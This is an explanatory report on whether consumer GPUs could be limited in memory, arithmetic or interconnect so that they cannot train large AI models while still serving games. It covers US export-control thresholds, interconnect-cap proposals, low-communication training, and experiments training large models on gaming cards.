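# Disabling Consumer GPUs for Large-Model Training: Hardware Limits and the Weakness of Firmware Locks

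## What large-model training asks of a graphics card, and where a limit can be placed

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is a chip that does the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Engineers developed it to draw the images in computer games, which require similar calculations for millions of pixels dozens of times a second. GPUs are also good at training artificial intelligence (AI) models, such as the language model behind a chatbot, because training consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Makers therefore sell both consumer GPUs, which come on cards for games and personal computers, and data-centre GPUs, which cost far more and go into servers, often thousands of them in one building.

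The United States restricts sales of the most powerful data-centre GPUs to China and some other countries, but treats consumer GPUs more leniently. Consumer GPUs can also train models, so some officials and analysts have asked whether manufacturers could limit them in a way that makes them useless for training large models but still good for games. Whether this would work depends on what training needs that games don't, and on how easily a buyer could remove the limit.

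### The parts of a card and how it starts

The GPU die, a piece of silicon a few centimetres across, holds thousands of small arithmetic units. On cards from NVIDIA, the largest maker, it also holds tensor cores, which multiply matrices (rectangular tables of numbers) and are used for both AI and upscaling game images. The memory chips, or VRAM, sit around the die and usually hold between 8 and 32 gigabytes on a consumer card. A much smaller rewritable chip stores the video BIOS, the firmware image that sets up the GPU at power-on. The die also has a few small controllers that run firmware to manage power, clock speeds and security. An edge connector plugs the card into the computer over a PCIe link. Other connectors bring in power and send images to a screen, and some cards have also had a connector for NVLink, NVIDIA's fast link between GPUs.

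At power-on the die first reads its fuses, one-time switches that the factory set to disable or configure parts of the chip. A controller on the die then fetches firmware from the video BIOS chip. On recent cards, the controller runs critical parts of that firmware only if they carry a valid cryptographic signature from the maker. The firmware sets voltages and clocks and tunes the connection to the VRAM. Meanwhile, the computer's own start-up software finds the card over PCIe and uses another part of the video BIOS to display the first picture. Once the operating system is running, it loads the driver, the program on the host computer that controls the GPU. The driver loads more firmware into the on-chip controllers, divides up the VRAM and sends work to the die. The video BIOS is little used after that.

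### What a training step uses

A language model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, arranged in layers of matrices. Training adjusts them by repeating a three-part step many times. In the forward pass, the GPU runs a batch of text through the layers, and the model predicts each next token (a word or piece of a word). In the backward pass, the GPU works through the layers in reverse and computes each parameter's gradient, which measures how a small change in that parameter would alter the prediction error. In the weight update, the GPU shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

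The requirements of a training step are easiest to see with a hypothetical card that performs 300 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, holds 32 gigabytes of VRAM, and moves one terabyte per second between VRAM and the GPU die. The model in this example has 7 billion parameters, which is small by present standards.

Each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and about twice as many in the backward pass, so training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens of text therefore takes 6 × 7 billion × 15 trillion, or about 6 × 10²³ operations. The card would need about 67 years at its theoretical peak speed. A model ten times larger would take ten times as long on the same text, which is why developers use thousands of chips in parallel.

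Memory capacity is the next constraint. In a common training method, the GPU stores a 16-bit working copy of each parameter (2 bytes) and a more precise 32-bit copy (4 bytes), along with a 16-bit gradient (2 bytes) and two running averages used to calculate the update (8 bytes). At 16 bytes per parameter, the whole model takes 112 gigabytes, which requires at least four such cards. The GPU also needs memory for the intermediate results of the forward pass, which it keeps for the backward pass.

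Memory bandwidth limits how quickly the arithmetic units receive data. At one terabyte per second, the card must perform 300 operations on every byte it fetches to reach its peak speed. Large matrix multiplications can do this because they use each number many times. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations and moves at least 6n² bytes at 16 bits per number, which gives n/3 operations per byte, so matrices of about 900 rows or more are enough in principle. The weight update moves nearly 30 bytes per parameter but performs perhaps a dozen operations on them, so its speed depends almost entirely on memory bandwidth.

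The speed of the interconnect matters as soon as there is more than one card. Suppose the 112 gigabytes are split across the cards. In every step, each card then has to collect the working copy of the whole model for the forward pass (14 gigabytes), collect it again for the backward pass, and send out a similar volume of gradients, about 42 gigabytes in all. This takes 1.3 seconds over a PCIe link at 32 gigabytes per second and 34 seconds over an ordinary 10-gigabit network. If each card handles 8,192 tokens per step, its arithmetic takes a little over one second, so on the slow network it would be idle nearly all the time. Larger batches reduce the share of time spent on communication, but they need more memory for intermediate results.

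A game on a single card uses three of these four resources. It needs plenty of arithmetic, though mostly on 32-bit numbers outside the tensor cores. It needs memory bandwidth to read textures and write finished frames, and enough capacity to hold the scene. It has hardly any use for a link to another GPU, so a maker can leave out NVLink without affecting gamers. But the card still needs PCIe to receive scenes and instructions from the computer, and data for other cards can travel over the same connector.

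Consumer cards are already less suited to large-model training than data-centre GPUs. For *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the think tank IAPS (the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy) reviewed the literature and interviewed specialists in distributed computing. It found practical obstacles in driver software, the shape of the cards and access to support, and judged that a substantial engineering effort could overcome them. Consumer cards would still have lower throughput, mainly because of weaker arithmetic performance and lower memory bandwidth. IAPS estimated that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as consumer cards in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. A gap of that size makes training on consumer cards slower and more awkward but does not prevent it.

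### Where a limit can sit

A maker can deliberately widen the gap at several levels, and the changes are much harder to undo at some levels than at others.

Licence terms are the weakest kind of limit because they don't change the card. As IAPS points out, NVIDIA's licence for its consumer driver already prohibits use in data centres, but the card runs just as fast for a buyer who ignores the clause. The maker can sue, void the warranty or refuse support, but only if it learns of the breach and can reach the buyer.

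A limit in the driver affects how the card behaves, but it depends on the owner running that driver unaltered. The owner controls the computer the driver runs on, and so can alter it.

Moving the limit into the video BIOS puts it on the card instead of the host computer. However, the BIOS image is stored on a rewritable chip so that makers can correct faults after sale. Unless something else on the card checks the image, the owner can remove the limit by overwriting the image.

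Signed firmware supplies such a check. The maker signs each image with a secret key, and the die verifies the signature using its root of trust, the unchangeable code and keys in the silicon on which every later check depends. An owner can still write a different image to the chip, but the controllers will not run it. The protection depends on the maker keeping its key secret and on the checking code having no exploitable flaw. The die must also reject any older image that the maker signed without the limit, even though its signature is genuine.

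Fuses are more permanent because, unlike a memory chip, they can't be rewritten. A fuse that physically cuts off a block of circuits needs no software to enforce the limit. But some fuses only store a setting that firmware reads and obeys, and a limit of that kind is no stronger than the firmware.

The hardest limit to undo is a circuit left off the die, because adding it would mean making a new chip. Parts left off the board around the die are easier to add. If the die can address more memory than the maker fitted, a skilled workshop may be able to fit the rest, as some have done with cards already on sale.

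A limit built into the silicon is permanent, so any mistake in it stays for the life of the product. If a driver limit slows down a game by mistake, the maker can correct it within days.

A limit that depends on a check can fail open or fail closed when the check is missing. Suppose a maker wants a card to train models at half speed. It could ship a chip that runs at full speed, with a firmware routine that recognises training and slows the chip down. This lock fails open, because nothing slows the chip if the routine is absent. Alternatively, the chip could start at half speed and rise to full speed only after the firmware has verified a permit. Without the routine the card stays slow, so the lock fails closed. An attacker then gains nothing by deleting the check and has to forge its approval instead, but a bug can also leave an honest customer with a slow card. Gamers need most of the chip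 at full speed from the start, so a fail-closed lock suits a function that games rarely use, such as fast links between cards, much better than it suits arithmetic in general.

### How US export rules tell the two kinds of chip apart

None of these technical limits is part of the legal definition of a consumer chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the office of the US Department of Commerce that runs export controls, relies on a measure of arithmetic and on the purpose for which a company designs and sells the chip. The control-list entry for advanced chips, 3A090, stands in full in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

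TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak in trillions of multiply-accumulate computations per second. Datasheets count the multiplication and the addition separately, so they list 2 × MacTOPS. The imagined card above performs 150 trillion multiply-accumulates per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 150 × 16 = 4,800, exactly the main threshold. A chip with a datasheet figure of 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has the same TPP. If a chip supports several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result.

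A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the die in square millimetres. It catches smaller chips that a buyer could combine. A data-centre chip falls under the strictest part of the entry if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 5.92. A chip with a TPP of 3,600 and a die area of 600 square millimetres has a density of 6.0, so it would be covered if sold for data centres. The same chip would be exempt if sold for games, because a note excludes chips below 4,800 TPP that are not "designed or marketed" for data centres.

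Consumer chips at or above 4,800 need a licence for export to China and other restricted destinations unless the exporter uses one of two exceptions. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created the first, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), where it also asked industry for technical ways to keep such chips out of large-model training. BIS added the second, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

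| TPP | Designed or marketed for data centres | Not designed or marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Licence needed; NAC and ACA not available | Licence needed unless NAC or ACA applies |
| 1,600 to just under 4,800 | Depends on TPP and performance density | Outside 3A090 |
| Below 1,600 | Outside 3A090 | Outside 3A090 |

NAC covers Macau, the countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5, which includes China) and companies with headquarters there. *Notified Advanced Computing (NAC) and Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA)*, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regulation, requires the exporter to notify BIS at least 25 calendar days before shipping and supply the chip's TPP, its performance density and a document showing how the company designs and markets it. BIS can reply that the sale needs a licence. Its filing instructions, *Notification Advance Computing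 (NAC) process available*, allow one end user per notification and exclude distributors, so the procedure is awkward for goods normally sold through shops. ACA requires no notice and mainly applies to other groups of restricted countries.

The rules around these provisions have since changed several times. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. BIS rescinded it on 19 November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster reports in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) that the new rule restores the earlier licence requirements by country group and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Another firm, Holland & Knight, names two licence exceptions in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026)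 that disappear with the Diffusion Rule, and neither is NAC or ACA. The separate treatment of consumer chips therefore appears to stand, although the November rule amends the parts of the regulations that contain it, and details of the wording may have changed.

The same rule requires a licence for chips bound for any data centre that gives companies from China and the other embargoed countries remote access to more than 12 million TPP in total. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) repeats a TechCrunch estimate that this equals about 750 of NVIDIA's H100 or H200 data-centre GPUs. It also equals 2,500 consumer cards exactly at the 4,800 TPP threshold. The control applies to chips that 3A090 covers, so cards just under the threshold would stay outside it as long as the exemption for consumer chips is unchanged.

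TPP measures one of the four resources that training uses, but BIS also has definitions for the others. Since January 2026, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has required companies that want case-by-case review of a licence to sell H200-class chips to China to declare the chips' memory bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth and the capacity of any memory inside the package. A consumer card's VRAM would count towards memory bandwidth but not capacity, because it sits outside the package. None of the 3A090 thresholds for processors uses these figures.

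The entry also calculates TPP at the theoretical maximum, which it treats as the highest value the manufacturer claims for the chip. It does not specify how hard a limit must be to remove before the lower figure counts, so a driver lock and a missing circuit could in principle produce the same calculated TPP. IAPS advised BIS to work towards a technical test but keep the "designed or marketed" test for now, because chip designers can tailor a product to avoid a precise specification and IAPS knew of no proposed specification good enough to prevent this.

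## Proposed cuts, and calculations of what they would do to training and to games

In its October 2023 request for technical ideas, the Bureau of Industry and Security suggested that chips covered by 3A090 could become exempt from the controls if a limit stopped them from working together in large numbers to train large AI models. Its example concerned the links between chips, and most later proposals build on that idea. A cut in memory would be simpler to define but is easier for a developer to work around.

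### Proposals to limit links

In the BIS example, a company sells a product containing up to 256 AI accelerators (GPUs or similar chips), along with ordinary processors and network cards. The chips exchange data with each other at full speed, but the product's connection to anything outside it is limited to 1 gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each device proves to the others that it belongs to the set with a cryptographic signature, made using a private key stored in tamperproof silicon. BIS thought such a product could be useless for training the large models it was concerned about but still able to train small and medium ones. It asked for designs that would be difficult to circumvent, and for estimates of their cost, time to market and demand.

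Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, a US policy research organisation, named this design the fixed set in 2024. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes it more fully. In its version, each chip is allowed to connect at high speed only with the other chips in its group, or pod, and a root of trust protects the list of permitted connections. The chips also check their firmware for changes and the pod for extra chips, and stop working if they find either.

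The same paper describes a looser alternative, the adjustable cap. Every chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of each chip it connects to, and can connect only up to a maximum number of partners. Only a trusted body such as a regulator can change the maximum. This would suit large installations, where some chips always need replacing. In a fixed set, a replacement chip isn't on the permitted list, and O'Gara and colleagues leave open how an owner could add it securely.

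They are also unsure which component should enforce the limit. Software that manages a whole cluster can map how everything is connected, but the cluster's owner may be able to tamper with it easily. A chip or a network switch is harder to tamper with but can detect only the devices attached to it. One solution is for each chip to encrypt everything it sends to other chips, so that whoever hands out the keys decides which chips can work together. NVIDIA's H100 already has circuits that encrypt its PCIe traffic, and would probably need more of them for NVLink. The scheme's security depends on how well the keys are protected.

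*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes a limit for chips already in data centres, so a government would not have to wait for new ones. The operator would arrange the chips in pods of 128. Special network equipment would connect each pod to the outside at either full speed, around 400 gigabits per second, or 1 megabit per second (125 kilobytes per second), which is 1/8,000 of the BIS figure. Inspectors and security cameras would monitor which setting was in use. The aim is to make large training runs take about 100 times as long while still allowing each pod to do inference (running a finished model to answer users).

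Loading a large model into a pod at 1 megabit per second would take about 75 days, so the operator would occasionally need full speed, perhaps once every 48 hours. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in less than two years. But a government that changed its mind could simply change the equipment back.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare limits of this kind on a building's cables and switches with limits inside the chip. They expect limits on cables and switches to be quicker to introduce and chip-level limits to be more robust, but they doubt that either will stay effective for long, because developers keep finding ways to train with less communication. They would use both only alongside a mechanism that tracks total computation.

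All these proposals are for data-centre equipment. O'Gara and colleagues do mention that some customers have bought gaming GPUs in bulk and connected them to train AI models, in breach of NVIDIA's terms. They suggest that a chip company might welcome a technical way to keep each product in its own market, but they don't calculate how such a limit would affect games.

### A ceiling on memory

Under one informal suggestion, a regulator would cap the VRAM of enthusiast cards and reset the cap every year after a risk assessment. Professional cards would be exempt. The cap would not need keys, inspectors or changes to the GPU die.

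A maker could get around a VRAM ceiling by replacing one large GPU with two smaller ones, each just under the ceiling, that together offer the same training performance for the same money and electricity. IAPS saw this weakness in precise specifications generally. A rule about whether the chips are in a data centre is harder to dodge this way. Ordinary buyers would also notice a VRAM ceiling, because memory is one of the main differences between gaming cards.

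A regulator could apply a memory limit to clusters instead of cards. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, recommends that owners register any cluster above a certain total of accelerator memory, even if its arithmetic speed is below the registration threshold. Otherwise a developer could choose chips with a lot of memory relative to their speed, such as NVIDIA's older 80-gigabyte A100, and fit a larger model into each unregistered cluster.

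### How much a memory cut would hurt

A model with 70 billion parameters is a useful test case because it is too large for any one card but well below the size of the largest models. At 16 bytes per parameter, its training state (the parameters, gradients and running averages) takes 1,120 gigabytes. Holding this would take eight data-centre GPUs with 141 gigabytes each, 35 consumer cards with 32 gigabytes each, or 140 consumer cards with 8 gigabytes each. These are minimum numbers, since intermediate results also need memory.

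So a cut from 32 to 8 gigabytes quadruples the minimum number of cards. But a developer needs many more cards than the minimum to finish a large training run in reasonable time. Suppose the card described earlier, with a peak of 300 trillion operations per second, sustains 40% of that peak. Training the model on 15 trillion tokens takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so finishing in 100 days would take about 6,100 cards. Even with 8 gigabytes each, these cards would have about 49,000 gigabytes in total, more than 40 times the size of the training state.

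Small cards would still be awkward to use. A model of this size typically has about 80 layers, each with 14 gigabytes of training state. A developer with 32-gigabyte cards can put two layers on each card and pass results along a chain of 40 cards. An 8-gigabyte card can't hold even one layer, so several cards would have to share it and exchange partial results several times within the layer for every batch of text. Much of the harm from the memory cut therefore comes from the extra traffic between cards, and would be smaller for a developer with fast links.

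Splitting a model between machines is an established technique. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* notes that it lets consumer GPUs and other hardware with little memory take part in training without limiting the model's size.

The training state also doesn't have to be in VRAM. *MegaTrain*, a 2026 paper by Yuan and colleagues listed in the online *‘AI hardware’ directory*, covers full-precision training of models with more than 100 billion parameters on a single GPU. At 16 bytes per parameter, such a model needs at least 1,600 gigabytes. No single GPU has that much VRAM, so most of the state must be somewhere else, such as the computer's main memory. The card counts above hold only for developers who keep the whole training state in VRAM.

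### How much a link cut would hurt

For the links, suppose a developer has several of the 256-accelerator sets in the BIS example. Each accelerator sustains 400 trillion operations per second, and each set has its own copy of the 70-billion-parameter model. Each set processes 4 million tokens per step. That takes 6 × 70 billion × 4 million, or about 1.7 × 10¹⁸, operations, which the set completes in 16 seconds.

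The sets then have to average their gradients, so that all the copies stay the same. At 2 bytes each, the gradients take 140 gigabytes. In a common method that needs no central server, the sets pass pieces of the gradients around a ring, once to add them up and once more to distribute the totals. Each set therefore sends about 280 gigabytes and receives as much. The time this takes depends on the link:

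- 0.6 seconds at 450 gigabytes per second, the speed of NVLink on an H100 in one direction
- 4.4 seconds at 64 gigabytes per second, about the most that a current PCIe slot carries in one direction
- 280 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second, the limit in the BIS example

Under the BIS limit, a step takes 296 seconds instead of 16, or 18 times as long. Two joined sets would train the model more slowly than either one alone. The developer would need 18 sets, with about 4,600 accelerators, to match the speed of one.

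A single set could still train the model on 1.4 trillion tokens (20 per parameter, a common rule of thumb for efficient training) in a little over two months, but 15 trillion tokens would take almost two years. This roughly matches BIS's stated aim of permitting small and medium-sized training while preventing the largest.

The calculation assumes that the sets exchange gradients at every step, but they don't have to. In low-communication training, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the groups average their changes. The best-known such method is DiLoCo, from 2023. If the sets exchange once every 500 steps, the 280 seconds average 0.56 seconds per step, and the BIS limit slows training by only about 3%. The copies drift apart between exchanges, which can make training less efficient, but this loss is small compared with an 18-fold slowdown. In a simulation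 by Rahman, training over links of 100 megabits per second, 80 times slower than the BIS limit, was only about three times as expensive as in a single data centre.

### How low the limit would have to be

A developer can also compress the data in each exchange. The combined effect is easy to write down if the chips wait while the exchange takes place:

slowdown = 1 + V ÷ (H × c × B × T)

V is the uncompressed volume of an exchange, H the number of steps between exchanges, c the compression factor, B the bandwidth and T the computing time per step. In this example V is 280 gigabytes and T is 16.4 seconds. The table gives the slowdown for four limits on the outside link of each set. It does not include any loss of training efficiency.

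| Limit per set | Exchange at every step | Every 500 steps | Every 500 steps, compressed 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabyte per second | 18 times | 1.03 times | 1.00 times |
| 10 megabits per second | 14,000 times | 28 times | 1.3 times |
| 1 megabit per second | 137,000 times | 274 times | 3.7 times |
| 100 kilobits per second | 1.4 million times | 2,700 times | 28 times |

A slowdown of 28 means a developer would need 28 sets to match one set working alone. That is effectively a ban for someone with three sets, but only an expensive inconvenience for someone with a thousand.

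Later proposals suggest limits further down this table. In *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) built a small prototype and suggested a limit of 1 to 10 megabits per second between servers. A related proposal, *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training*, describes limiters down to 100 kilobits per second as practical with a year's notice.

Scher and Thiergart base their limit of 1 megabit (125 kilobytes) per second on a calculation for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's model with 405 billion parameters. Its gradients take up about 812 gigabytes, and a pod of 128 H100s needs 6.2 seconds to compute a step, so ordinary training would require 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. If a developer exchanged data 100 times less often and compressed it 100-fold, the requirement would fall to 13.1 megabytes per second, still about 100 times the limit.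 They estimate that a pod doing inference needs at most 85 kilobytes per second for its text, which fits within the limit.

The 10,000-fold saving is a rough estimate, partly because the compression result comes from fine-tuning, which adjusts an already trained model. Epoch AI estimates that a newer version of DiLoCo, combined with compression, gives a total saving of only about 100-fold. If that were the most a developer could achieve, the limit would be far stricter than it needs to be.

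It could also be too generous. With the same 10,000-fold saving, a limit of 1 megabit per second would slow the 70-billion-parameter example by only 8 to 15 times, depending on how the sets exchange data. The model is smaller, so there is less to send, and each set computes for 16 seconds between steps instead of 6. A developer can influence both factors by training a smaller model on more text or processing more tokens per step. Either change weakens any fixed limit, although very large steps eventually use computation less efficiently.

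Splitting one model across pods looks less promising for the developer than giving each pod a copy. Scher and Thiergart calculate that a chain of 128 pods, linked at 1 megabit per second, could pass on 12.5 tokens per second. Even if a developer could raise this rate 100-fold, training would be about 2,000 times slower than it was for Llama.

Any limit must be high enough to allow inference, and that minimum is rising. Sarbakysh and Moskvin estimate that a server with 72 recent GPUs, running the 671-billion-parameter Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, could need about 1.4 megabytes per second for text input and output. This is more than ten times the limit in the 2024 proposal and slightly above the top of their own range, but still far below the 260 gigabytes per second they estimate for ordinary training of the same model. Low-communication training narrows that gap, and whether any workable limit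 exists depends on how far it can do so.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviewed 20 mechanisms and found no published quantitative analysis of which bandwidth threshold would prevent the largest training runs and still permit legitimate high-performance computing. The pod calculation was already public, but its figure was presented as illustrative, and it compares training only with inference. A weather model or a molecular simulation may need fast links between hundreds of chips, as training does. O'Gara and colleagues had also listed the pod's size and outside bandwidth as open questions. The prototype that followed in July 2026 supplies a range, but again for distinguishing training from inference. Ansari rates limits inside the chip as speculative and limits on a data centre's network as achievable in the near term.

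### The same cuts applied to games

A limit on gaming cards should be judged by its effect on games rather than on inference. It could make a game unplayable while still allowing text generation, or it may not affect games at all even though it would be unworkable in a data centre. The three possible cuts affect games in very different ways.

**Memory.** A game fills much of the VRAM with textures, the images that cover the surfaces of objects. A texture of 4,096 by 4,096 pixels takes about 22 megabytes in a common compressed format, including the smaller copies used for distant objects, so about 350 of them would fill an 8-gigabyte card. If the textures don't fit, the card has to fetch some from main memory over PCIe, at 64 gigabytes per second or less, instead of from VRAM at perhaps 1,000. The game then stutters, or the player has to accept blurrier surfaces.

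A lower memory limit harms anyone who plays at high detail. A developer with thousands of cards can work around it by splitting the model across more of them or keeping part of it in main memory, but a gamer with one card cannot. Of the three cuts, this one is the worst at limiting training without harming games.

**Arithmetic.** Games use tensor cores mainly for upscaling, in which the card draws a frame at low resolution and a small AI model fills in the detail. Suppose a game runs at 60 frames per second, or 16.7 milliseconds per frame, and upscaling takes 1 millisecond of that. Halving the speed of the tensor cores would add 1 millisecond to each frame and lower the frame rate to about 57, which hardly anyone would notice. The arithmetic of training would take twice as long.

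A deeper cut is less attractive. With the tensor cores at a tenth of their original speed, upscaling takes 10 milliseconds and the game drops to 39 frames per second. But training slows less than tenfold, because a developer can use the ordinary arithmetic units instead. If these manage 100 trillion operations per second and the tensor cores originally managed 300 trillion, training never becomes more than about three times slower, however far the maker cuts the tensor cores. The maker can't slow the ordinary units without hurting every game, because they do most of the rendering.

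A developer can also make up for slower arithmetic by buying more cards, as long as the links can carry the traffic. Slower cards send less data per second over the links because they produce gradients less often. In the example with the BIS limit and an exchange at every step, halving the arithmetic speed raises the time per step only from 296 to 313 seconds. If a maker combined the two cuts, slowing the arithmetic would add little to training time unless developers had already found a way around the link limit.

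Removing NVLink would not affect games, but every card still needs PCIe. O'Gara and colleagues note that chips with no direct link could still exchange data through the computer's main processor, with some loss of speed. Textures and another card's gradients both reach the card as data from main memory, so it can't distinguish them. The identity checks of a fixed set don't help either, because the card is exchanging data with its own computer and not directly with another GPU.

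The maker could slow down PCIe, but by far less than the pod proposal requires. Filling 8 gigabytes of VRAM takes an eighth of a second at 64 gigabytes per second, 8 seconds at 1 gigabyte per second and 18 hours at 1 megabit per second.

Limiting only the data that the card sends over PCIe is more promising. BIS asked for a cap in "at least one" direction, and games send the card much more data than it returns. Textures and instructions go in over PCIe, while the finished picture normally leaves through the display connector, so the card mostly sends the computer short messages and the occasional screenshot. However, many gaming laptops send finished frames back over PCIe for a second graphics chip to display, which takes about 2 gigabytes per second at 4K resolution and 60 frames per second. Video editing and scientific software can also return large amounts of data.

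Such a cap would have to be well below 1 gigabyte per second to stop training. One gigabyte per second is effective in the BIS example because 256 accelerators share it, but here each card would have that much to itself. For example, 240 of the imagined 32-gigabyte cards could be arranged in six chains of 40, with two layers of the 70-billion-parameter model on each card. At their realistic speed, they would need about 58 seconds of computing for a step of 4 million tokens. If the layers represent each token as 8,192 16-bit numbers, a typical width, each card has to pass about 22 gigabytes of results and gradients along its chain and send another 6 gigabytes to average its gradients with the other chains. At 1 gigabyte per second this takes 28 seconds, so a step takes at most one and a half times as long as the computing alone, and less if the cards send and compute at the same time.

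At 10 megabytes per second, the same traffic takes about 2,800 seconds, and training becomes nearly 50 times slower. Many desktop games would probably still be playable, since a 4K screenshot, at 33 megabytes uncompressed, would take about three seconds to leave the card. The developer could again compress the traffic, and a 100-fold reduction would bring the time back to 28 seconds, if the results passed between layers can be compressed that much without harming training.

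A strict cap on outgoing data would also make memory a tighter limit on model size. A developer could no longer easily spread a model over many cards, so each card would have to hold a complete copy and share its changes with the others only rarely. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32-gigabyte card has room for a model of 2 billion parameters and an 8-gigabyte card for one of 500 million. Keeping the training state in main memory would only partly solve this, because the card would still have to send its gradients there. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the gradients amount to 140 gigabytes per update, which would take almost four hours to send at 10 megabytes per second.

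In theory, limiting the links between cards is the best way to hinder large-model training while sparing games, provided that the maker removes NVLink and also caps what the card sends over PCIe. Halving the speed of the tensor cores would affect gamers little, but a developer could compensate by using twice as many cards. Lowering the memory ceiling would affect gamers before it hindered a large developer.

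## Simulations and training experiments with less memory, slower arithmetic and slower links

The estimates in the previous section rely on round numbers and guesses about how well developers can adapt. Researchers have tested parts of the question more directly. A Princeton group simulated a GPU with reduced resources, several groups have trained models too large for their cards' VRAM, and others have trained over ordinary internet connections. Most of these researchers wanted to make training cheaper, so almost none of this work covers games.

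### Cutting the memory system of a simulated GPU

In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) simulated NVIDIA's A100, a data-centre GPU, clock cycle by clock cycle. They cut one resource at a time to an eighth of its normal level, or made a delay eight times longer, and measured how much a language model slowed down.

The model was answering requests, not training. This work has two phases. The GPU first processes the whole prompt at once, so it can use each weight for thousands of tokens. It then generates the answer one token at a time, and spends much of that phase waiting for data. The two phases turned out to depend on different parts of the chip:

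| Resource cut to one eighth | Speed lost when processing prompts | Speed lost when generating tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity of the cache (a small, fast memory on the die that all cores share) | 80% | 3% |
| Rate at which the cache sends data | 66% | 19% |
| Access to the cores' own local memory | 63% | 17% |
| Bandwidth of the GPU's main memory | 34% | 51% |
| Speed of the cache's response (delay eight times longer) | 3% | 80% |

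An 80% loss means the work takes five times as long. When Ma and colleagues varied the number of tokens in a batch, the results switched from the pattern in the right-hand column to the one in the left-hand column between 512 and 1,024 tokens. A training step usually handles thousands of tokens, so a smaller cache would probably slow training a great deal, and a slower cache response would hardly affect it. But this is an extrapolation, because the simulation covers neither training nor consumer cards. It also leaves out VRAM capacity and the links between GPUs, which most proposals would limit.

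Ma and colleagues also ran six programs unrelated to language models, including scientific and graphics software. The cuts to the cache slowed these programs much less than they slowed the language model, whereas switching off whole cores slowed nearly everything. This suggests that a manufacturer could limit language models more selectively than by reducing the number of cores. None of the six programs was a commercial game, though, so the effect of a smaller cache on frame rates is still unknown.

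### Training with too little VRAM

A card with 16 gigabytes of VRAM can hold the training state of a model with at most one billion parameters, at 16 bytes per parameter. Real systems come close to this. Schultheis and Alistarh (2025), in *LLMQ*, could train a model with 0.5 billion parameters on a 16-gigabyte RTX 5060 Ti, a mid-range gaming card, but ran out of memory at 1.5 billion. They then raised the limit to 7 billion on the same card in three ways:

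- They stored the two running averages for each parameter as 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones, and kept only a 16-bit copy of the parameters.
- They threw away most intermediate results of the forward pass and computed them again during the backward pass.
- They moved nearly everything else to host memory, the ordinary memory of the computer. The card held only two layers at a time, one in use and one on its way in or out.

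The 7-billion-parameter model needed about 54 gigabytes of host memory, which a well-equipped gaming PC can have.

In *MegaTrain*, Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026) went further and kept the entire training state in host memory. While the card computes one layer, it receives the parameters for the next, and it discards each layer's parameters after using them. In the backward pass, the card sends each layer's gradients back to host memory, and the computer's main processor updates the parameters. The amount of data transferred per step depends on the model's size, not the number of tokens, so a large batch gives the card enough work to keep it busy during the transfers. They trained models with up to 120 billion parameters this way on a single H200 with 1.5 terabytes of host memory.

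*SlideDP* (2026) describes a similar method that uses several cards at once. The table compares the largest models trained with the three systems on gaming cards. The last column gives the arithmetic speed the systems reached as a share of the cards' theoretical maximum.

| System | Cards | Parameters | Tokens per second | Share of maximum speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMQ | One RTX 5060 Ti, 16 GB | 7 billion | 1,400 | 70% |
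| LLMQ | One RTX 4090, 24 GB | 14 billion | 2,000 | 55% |
| LLMQ | Four RTX 4090s | 32 billion | 3,400 | 51% |
| MegaTrain | One RTX 3090, 24 GB | 14 billion | 341 | 21% |
| SlideDP | Four RTX 4090s | 72 billion | about 550 | 36% |

The slowdown from having too little VRAM varies a lot. In 16-bit training, the RTX 5060 Ti reached 85% of its maximum speed with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and still reached 79% with a 7-billion one. The RTX 4090 fell from 81% at 1.5 billion parameters to 59% at 14 billion. It does arithmetic about three times as fast as the RTX 5060 Ti but has the same PCIe bandwidth, so it finishes each layer sooner and is more likely to wait for the next. A manufacturer that slowed a card's arithmetic would therefore also make the lack of VRAM easier to work around.

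Gaming cards fall further behind data-centre cards on very large models. In the *SlideDP* tests, four RTX 4090s sustained 429 to 470 trillion operations per second on models with up to 32 billion parameters, but only 240 trillion at 72 billion. Four H100s sustained about 1,800 to 2,000 trillion at every size from 4 to 72 billion. The H100s were therefore about four times as fast on models up to 32 billion parameters and about eight times as fast at 72 billion. By Schultheis and Alistarh's figures, an H100 costs about 15 times as much as an RTX 4090, so the gaming cards still did more work per dollar.

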